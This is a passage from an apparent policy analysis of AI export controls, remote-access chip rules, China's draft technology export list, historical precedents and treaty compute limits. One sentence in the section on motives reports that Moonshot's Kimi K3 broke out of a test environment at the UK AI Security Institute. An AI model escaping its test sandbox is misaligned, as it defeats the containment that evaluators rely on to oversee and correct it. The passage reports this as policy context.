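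Incumbents can also act against the follower instead of compensating it. In Powell's terms, they use a temporary advantage to lock in a better position. In AI, they could do this by restricting chips and models, as nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules after India's 1974 test, and would rarely go to war. In the example, controls that delayed diffusion from year 4 to year 8 would cut the value of refusing from 4.02 to 2.70, which could be enough for the follower to accept a promise it would otherwise have rejected.

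It would be enough only if the state still trusted the incumbents. Suppose the state thought p was 0.8 before the controls and now thinks it is 0.2. Joining is then worth 2.50, less than refusing, so the state stays out, poorer than before and with new reasons for resentment. If p fell only to 0.4, joining would be worth 2.80 and the state would sign, though it would still be much worse off than if the incumbents had left diffusion alone.

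Spaniel finds that higher costs can benefit both sides, since making a bomb more expensive can save a state from wasting money on a programme. But an excluded state that downloads a finished AI model spends very little, so controls that take the model away save it almost nothing.

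## Do leading states respond to diffusion by tightening restrictions?

Leading states sometimes respond to diffusion by tightening restrictions, but less regularly than the bargaining models suggest. Within five weeks in the autumn of 2026, the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China proposed export licences for its strongest models. In the previous two years, however, the United States loosened its chip rules about as often as it tightened them. Most of the loosening came after DeepSeek showed how small the American lead could be.

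### American rules before DeepSeek

Until 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips, so it could accept the diffusion of older ones. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under that aim, every Chinese advance counts as a loss. The aim is also hard to combine with a sunset, because a government that wants the largest possible lead never has a lead big enough to let its restrictions expire.

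The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and banned the H800, Nvidia's weakened version, a year later. BIS says both rounds targeted chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added the very fast memory that AI chips need. A summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

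The broadest rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could import advanced chips almost freely, most other countries (including India and Indonesia) faced limits, and China remained barred. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it did not restrict published weights. In the same week, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips.

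DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January, a few days after both rules came out, so neither could have been a response to it. Officials were trying to prevent diffusion they expected.

### Reversals after DeepSeek

US policy in 2025 only partly fits the prediction that leading states tighten restrictions when a follower gets close. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia told investors that the government feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. But in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them.

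In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. BIS would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse. A company could ship to China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

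By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In practice, the policy had moved back towards the one Sullivan had abandoned. Trump's remark about future Blackwell sales is consistent with that shift.

The case for selling chips to China also relied on diffusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies will learn to make good chips anyway, the United States may as well take the revenue and deprive Huawei of customers. Expecting diffusion can therefore lead a government either to restrict more or to sell while it can.

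After sales resumed, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. Beijing was also holding chips back, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 chips had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate.

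### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as Chinese purchases fell. A 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along.

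The new rule appeared on 16 November and took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of aggregate *total processing performance* (TPP). The same limit covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. TPP measures a chip's speed and is roughly

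TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise numbers. A total of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, close to Reuters' figure of roughly 750.

A Chinese company could still do a good deal below the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 760 chips could repeat that run in about five months. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest known Chinese runs, would take the same chips nearly three years at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. The rule therefore allows a repeat of the low-compute successes of 2024 but blocks flagship training. Spreading the work over several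 sites would not help, because data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together towards the threshold (National Law Review, 2026).

The rule is not an outright ban, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, can qualify for an exemption. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre also needs a licence if someone else uses its chips to train models for a Chinese company.

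The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even when no Chinese customer is involved, because the US government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. A company in Jakarta that wants chips for its own use must now wait for a licence because of what others in the region did.

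The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. India no longer faced limits on its chip imports, while Indonesia went from Biden's unenforced limits to a licence requirement that took effect immediately.

The US government was divided over the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court might ask why BIS now has that power without the bill.

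### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Two Chinese companies already expect delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

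Longer gaps between releases would leave everyone who downloads these models further behind the frontier. If each Moonshot flagship came out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and nobody else published anything better, users would be five months behind on average with six months between releases (two plus half of six). With twelve months between releases, they would be eight months behind on average.

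These forecasts come from anonymous people at companies that have reason to blame Washington for delays. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, and says its design lets it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies but suppliers may not yet have adjusted.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the restrictions could make China less vulnerable to foreign pressure over time. Restrictions that delay diffusion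 now may therefore make it harder to delay later.

### What American companies have done

American AI companies have their own reasons to stop rivals from catching up, and they can act without a new law. Their defences against distillation seem to have had an effect before the chip rule did. Anthropic says it detects and blocks distillation, and OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. One Reuters source said such safeguards had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation.

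Chan attributes the order of these effects to the stages of training involved. Distillation matters most in the later stages, which produce the smaller updates between flagship models, while chip restrictions matter most in pre-training, which takes far more compute. A company denied good answers to distill from releases its next update weeks or months late, but a company denied chips is late with its next generation of models.

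The defences work only to the extent that every leading company adopts them. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. When one company blocks distillation, its rivals' models become more attractive to followers, so how much a follower loses may depend on whichever company is slowest to protect its models.

Some companies have also limited who can use their strongest models. Shivam reports that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. This is a response to a kind of diffusion, but the worry is more about hackers than foreign governments. It still delays excluded states, since they cannot distil a model they cannot use, and a ministry in Nairobi also has to wait for access.

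### China's draft controls

China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October, a month before the American rule, so they were not retaliation for it. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the three tests for licensing a large model (10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a world top-ten rank), the ranking is the broadest because it covers general performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or usage. ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and that a top-ten rank in one narrow category might be enough to require a licence.

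Besides finished weights, the licence would cover source code, intermediate versions of the model, its design, and methods for training it or running it faster. Beijing thus wants control over the know-how that Chinese companies keep private even when they publish a model.

The draft would ban exports outright for a few uses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defence systems, and models that a company trained on what China classes as core data and offers as a service.

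The exemptions go beyond public weights and online services. The ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, companies that run models on their own cloud abroad, and joint research with foreigners, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The firm warns clients not to treat any of this as settled until the final list appears.

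Part of the announcement took effect on 16 October, and exporters must now register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, including for deals that were already in progress. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source publication. No earlier revision of the list came with interim registration, according to ChinaTalk, which interprets the requirement as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license.

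The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. Meanwhile, a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish the weights quickly, because the draft does not cover weights that are already public.

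Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. They also found that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing such abilities may help companies keep publishing their models, since the draft would ban exports of the most dangerous hacking technology and require licences for much of the rest. Alibaba's reason for withholding the weights is less clear. It may have anticipated the licence requirement, or it may have wanted customers to pay for the model.

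Companies that train models on barred chips now have another reason to withhold the weights, unrelated to Beijing, because publishing them could reveal the use of those chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, which suggest that their developers trained them on barred Blackwell chips.

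### Was diffusion the reason?

If leading states tighten restrictions because followers are catching up, they should be strictest when the gap is smallest. On the 17 benchmarks discussed earlier, open models were closest to the frontier around January 2025. Over the following year, the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and approved sales of two chips, the second more powerful than the first. The tightening came in late 2026, when most measures put Chinese models four to eight months behind, a typical gap.

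The US government has also not banned Chinese open-weight models, the most obvious route for diffusion, and prominent American developers build products on them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more American open models, and the November rule removed the only general US export control on model weights. The government did restrict two of Anthropic's closed models for 18 days in June 2026. This shows that it will act against a particular model it considers dangerous, but no general policy followed.

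The November rule fits the claim better, because it closed a route Chinese companies were using to get around existing controls, which is the reason BIS gave. But that route had been visible for about three years, so it does not explain why the government acted when it did. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Trump's party had just lost both chambers, and Huang had briefly lost his job in a scandal over possible Chinese access to Nvidia's technology. These events probably determined when the rule came out, though the use of rented chips explains its target.

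Trade bargaining explains the loosening better than the tightening. Trump allowed H200 sales after meeting Xi, during the tariff truce the two sides reached in October 2025. The November rule appeared three days before their summit, so it is very unlikely to have been a friendly gesture. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

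China's motives are mixed in a different way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials presented the draft as routine management aimed at no particular country. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China now exports technology as well as importing it and has to stop core technology from leaking out. Preventing such leaks is a response to diffusion by a country that has only recently had technology to protect. It also fits the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing reversed the deal. Under the draft, such a sale would need an export licence.

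ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets the wider October package less defensively, as regulators' search for new leverage while other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. On this reading, Beijing wants foreigners to keep using its technology so that it can threaten to withdraw it. The exemptions support this view for AI, because a government determined to stop its models from spreading would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for publishing them.

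Security incidents account for much of the rest. In October CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies in both countries would probably have become more careful about their models' hacking ability even if no rival state had been catching up.

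The table gives a judgement on each step, based on its timing, its design and what officials or companies said about it.

| Step | Likeliest main reason | Was it a response to diffusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, 2022 and 2023 | Military advantage | In advance; the 2023 round also closed a workaround |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Control over where advanced chips and models go | In advance |
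| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Fear of a Chinese supercomputer | Possibly; it followed R1 by three months |
| H20 and H200 sales allowed, 2025 | Trade bargaining and lobbying | Yes, in part, but by loosening |
| Limited release of Mythos, April 2026 | Hacking risk | Yes, to attackers more than states |
| Defences against distillation | Protection of the companies' products | Yes, directly |
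| China's draft, October 2026 | Protection of technology, security and leverage | Partly |
| Chinese firms' cuts to hacking ability | The draft and fear of misuse | To attackers more than states |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Closing a workaround, amid a scandal | Yes, to the spread of computing power |

The record suggests that leading states tighten restrictions selectively in response to diffusion. They tend to close a particular route once they know that a rival is using it, often late and after some event has made inaction embarrassing. They have been much less willing to stop the publication of models, perhaps because their own companies and allies benefit from it. These findings are tentative because they rest on two states and about four years of evidence.

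The restrictions of late 2026 limit excluded states' ownership of AI more than their use of it. American companies are still allowed to run advanced chips in Indonesia without a licence, and Chinese companies can still sell online access to their models. These states therefore still depend on foreign suppliers, as Indian critics complain.

They can also judge a promised sunset by the American record. The United States announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, dropped it four months later, and imposed a narrower one eighteen months after that. Dropping the first system showed that restrictions can end early, but no agreement required the government to do so, and nothing prevented it from imposing new restrictions afterwards.

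## What happened when earlier controlled technologies spread?

Governments have loosened some controls and tightened others as technologies spread. In the 1990s the United States raised or dropped its limits on fast computers and strong encryption as both became widely available. The countries that sell nuclear technology tightened their rules after India's bomb test in 1974, and again decades later. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest precedent for a promised sunset because it set dates for its limits to end, but it broke down before the main dates arrived.

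### Computers

During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of fast computers to Communist countries. It rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1992 any machine above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. Ordinary computers soon exceeded that limit. In 1993 an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to lift the limits because her company's workstations exceeded them.

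The story comes from Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned. They looked for the speed below which control had become hopeless, which they called the lower bound of controllability. It is the greater of two numbers:

- the speed of the fastest computer that governments and sellers cannot keep track of
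- the speed of the fastest computer already available in the countries of concern.

Sellers lose track of a computer when it is small, it sells in large numbers through dealers, and its owner can add processors without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues thought this happened about two years after a model's release. They put the lower bound for export controls at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000.

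To justify a limit, Goodman and colleagues also looked for military tasks that required more speed than the lower bound. One group, in weapons research, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, in military operations, at about 10,000. A sensible limit lay between the lower bound and these speeds. But the speed a given task needs falls slowly as software improves, while the lower bound rises quickly. They expected most of the tasks to be possible on uncontrollable machines by the end of the decade.

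Controls also pushed some countries to build their own supercomputers. India's weather bureau got an American Cray in 1986, under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built the Param by linking commercially available processors, and introduced it in 1992.

Clinton raised the limits in January 1996 because computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The table gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

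| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Joint definition of a supercomputer with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Faster machines and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Machines this fast would soon be widely available |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Ordinary business computers were nearing the old limits |
| February and August 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 | Wide commercial availability up to 28,000 |
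| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton wanted to end the controls, for lack of a meaningful measure |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Reportedly, a new Intel chip |

The US export limit on computer performance rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, but it still lagged behind the market. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that people were linking uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS. By 2004 an ordinary desktop was 30 to 60 times as fast as the supercomputer of 1992.

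It is doubtful that the early machines were uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that they were. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and Russia, China and India built only limited machines. GAO concluded that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The machines were called uncontrollable partly because Washington didn't want to pay for policing its own exporters. The 1996 change cut the number of licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

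Loosening export controls also let some computers reach prohibited buyers. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1997 Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to Russia, China and similar countries. It also required officials to check afterwards where the computers were, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Congress let the limits keep rising but kept these requirements, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing them.

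For the excluded countries, this worked like a series of small sunsets. Each computer became legal to buy at about the time it became hard to withhold, while the newest ones stayed restricted. Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips once Nvidia has something better follows the same pattern, as does the "sliding scale" that Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes, under which the limit on chips would move with performance.

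### Encryption and the test of foreign availability

American law also has a rule that can end a control once the technology has spread. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Congress first asked officials in 1969 to consider whether foreigners could get a controlled item elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 (text on Justia) directed the president not to control goods that were available abroad, unless he found that dropping the control would harm national security or foreign policy.

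Bureau of Industry and Security regulations set four conditions for *foreign availability*. The item must actually be available to the country in question, it must come from a source outside the United States, there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective, and its quality must be comparable to that of the controlled item.

A control that ends under this test can come back, as a chip-equipment case shows. In July 2014 an industry association, SEMI, told BIS that China could already get certain etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon, from a domestic source (Federal Register (2015)). BIS agreed in February 2015, and in May it let American companies sell the machines to civilian buyers without individual licences. But it abolished that exception in 2020, and since 2022 it has again restricted sales of much chip-making equipment to China.

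The president can also set the test aside, as Clinton did for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until late 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Clinton then moved commercial encryption products to ordinary export rules, but in his November 1996 order, in the Code of Federal Regulations, he declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. He added that the government could not discuss the foreign products in court without revealing secrets.

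That position lasted just over three years. The government first eased the rules for banks and for products with key recovery, a feature that lets the authorities obtain the key. In 1998 it eased them for 56-bit products generally and for stronger ones going to certain users, such as insurers. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review (Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*). The rule took effect in January 2000. It still banned exports to countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism and still required a review of some sales to foreign governments.

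The administration said it was adapting to market demand and new technology. Companies had been losing sales to foreign producers of comparable products in countries with weaker controls, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. Computer firms and privacy groups had also lobbied Congress, where five committees had worked on a bill to loosen the rules (Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*). So the spread of encryption ended most of the control through politics, after the president had blocked the legal route.

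An AI agreement could use the same test and promise to end a restriction once comparable AI is available elsewhere. The promise would be easy to believe because the incumbents would lose little by keeping it. But the excluded state would also gain little, since the promise would release only what it could already get. A would be barely larger than D in the earlier formula.

### Nuclear supply

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. This promise of access has no date or quantity, and the article does not list what suppliers must share.

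In May 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. Its members agreed to be especially cautious about selling plants that can make material for either power stations or bombs. These are enrichment plants, which concentrate the useful part of uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel.

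In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors only to states that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection. In early 2004, Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales of enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea became public. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. President George W. Bush then proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have working plants.

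A ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it would have made the divide between the two groups permanent, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree to it. In 2011 the group instead required buyers to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its inspections and accept a stricter inspection agreement. The last requirement included an allowance that suited Brazil and Argentina, which had their own joint inspection system.

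Suppliers say this respects Article IV, which does not mention enrichment and applies only to peaceful use. Many developing countries say it takes back part of what they received for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. Both readings are possible because the promise was vague. A promise of "access to advanced AI" could be disputed in the same way if it doesn't list what it includes.

India benefited from staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008, at the United States' urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule requiring full inspections, so that India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. The United States argued that this would draw India closer to the non-proliferation system, but it also wanted India as a partner and hoped to sell it reactors. A state that can manage outside an agreement for 34 years may get better terms than those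 that signed, which gives states less reason to sign early.

### Iran's dated limits

The July 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included restrictions with fixed sunsets. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, it could run only 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant, all of its oldest type. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN would lift sanctions.

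Advancing technology made the expiry dates look worse to the countries that had imposed the limits on Iran. Iran could keep developing better centrifuges. If a newer machine enriches uranium six times as fast, about 850 of them could replace all 5,060 old ones, so Iran would have far more enrichment capacity when the restriction ended than when it began. President Obama told an interviewer in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15 the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb might shrink "almost down to zero". He still thought a decade or more of limits was worth having.

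Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He called the deal's sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" but also had other objections, including Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021.

When the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran had already shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor core with concrete. Those steps were harder to reverse than the American concessions, because Washington could restore its sanctions with a signature. An excluded state that closed its data centres under an AI agreement would face the same imbalance.

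Only some of the restrictions due to end after 2018 ended on schedule. The UN arms embargo ended in October 2020 as planned, after the Security Council did not accept an American attempt to restore all UN sanctions. The UN's missile restrictions lapsed in October 2023, but Britain, France, Germany and the EU kept related sanctions that they had promised to lift. The remaining UN measures were due to end on 18 October 2025. Three weeks before that date, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore all the UN sanctions, citing Iran's breaches. Iran replied that the United States had broken the deal first, and Russia and China rejected the move.

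A sunset in year 10 thus depends on the agreement lasting until then. The agreement has to survive elections in the incumbent countries, and opponents have a reason to act before the sunset arrives. An AI agreement would face the same danger if each year of research made the end of the restrictions more alarming.

### What separates loosening from tightening

In 2023, CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the history of controls on dangerous technology. It found that the choice of control and its success depended on the wider security and economic context, the technology itself, how far it had spread, and the interests and ideas of those involved. The four cases suggest a more specific list of factors. The comparison in the table is a judgement based only on these cases.

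| | Computers | Encryption | Enrichment and reprocessing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial loss from control | Large | Large | Small beside reactor sales | Large, for chips and for models |
| Suppliers | Few, mostly American | Many | Few | Very few for the best chips, more for models |
| Form | Mass-produced goods | Information | Designs spread; machines and material are harder to get | Models are information, chips are goods |
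| Harm one user can do | Indirect help with weapons | Hidden communication | A nuclear bomb | Hacking now, perhaps biological weapons later |
| Outcome | Loosened | Loosened | Tightened | Both |

Few countries made fast computers and few made enrichment plants, but governments loosened controls on the computers and tightened them on the plants. The commercial loss from controls and the potential harm from sales explain this difference better than the number of suppliers or physical form. Nuclear suppliers kept selling reactors, which earn a lot of money and are hard to misuse under inspection, but held back the plants that earn little and can produce bomb material. Computers had a large market, and their military use was real but indirect. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules.

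AI chips resemble nuclear technology in that they have few suppliers and governments can intercept them, and they resemble computers in the money at stake. But American buyers account for most of the world's AI compute, so barring sales to smaller countries costs American sellers less than the computer controls did. That makes it easier for Washington to tighten the controls.

AI models are closer to encryption than to uranium enrichment, because anyone can copy them and several companies in more than one country publish them. They also come from the commercial sector, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observes that commercial technologies with military uses are harder to regulate, nationally and internationally. If the comparison with encryption held fully, the leading states would give up on controlling models within a few years. They might not, mainly because of the harm one user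 can do. A government that believed the next open model could help an amateur start an epidemic would treat it more like an enrichment plant than like encryption software.

The Stanford test gives a rough idea of how much controls can still withhold. For models, the lower bound is the best open-weight model, so a control can withhold only the most recent 4 to 10 months of progress. Chip controls can withhold far more, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

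The comparison is imperfect in several ways. In the 1990s the lower bound rose because supercomputers came to use the same processors as office workstations, but no such mass market yet supplies chips like Nvidia's best. Foreign buyers also had to import computers to use them, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting AI chips abroad, now an alternative to importing them, "a path of least resistance".

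The biggest difference between those cases and AI is political. The United States loosened its computer and encryption controls in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it had no rival of comparable strength. CoCom, through which the Western allies had coordinated their controls, dissolved in 1994 partly because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict. The United States now sees China as a rival of comparable strength in AI itself, so the kind of spread that would have led it to relax controls in 1996 may lead it to tighten them today.

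## Could a treaty stop open-weight release and publication?

A treaty could probably stop most new releases of strong open-weight models, because few companies can train them and governments can trace the chips those companies need. It would have to apply before a company published its model, cover nearly every country with large data centres, and restrict research as well as computing power. Some designers of strict agreements accept these requirements because they think a limit on training compute alone would not last.

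### Why a compute limit weakens with time

The fullest draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Finke used as a model. It would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP until the world can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times the cap.

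The compute needed for a given capability has fallen by about 3x a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued under the treaty, the cap would soon allow things it was meant to prevent. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. A legal run would match it after

ln(500) / ln(3) = 5.7 years,

or after 2.7 years if the fall were 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

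The treaty's managers could lower the cap every year to compensate. If it fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and the draft lets anyone train below that level without telling anybody. The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored data centres. That limit would have to shrink too, to the equivalent of one chip after two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt.

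Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of normal progress. A treaty body could plan for a steady decline in compute needs, but it might get no warning of a jump. Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting treaty has to limit research, though they call such limits "normally a bad idea".

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

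A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its training code, let officials see its data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. A university in Jakarta with 100 H100s would reach the lower threshold in a little over a day.

A separate limit would bar anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, that was about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit. The final stage, without the experimental R1-Zero, would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would be legal if both inspectors agreed.

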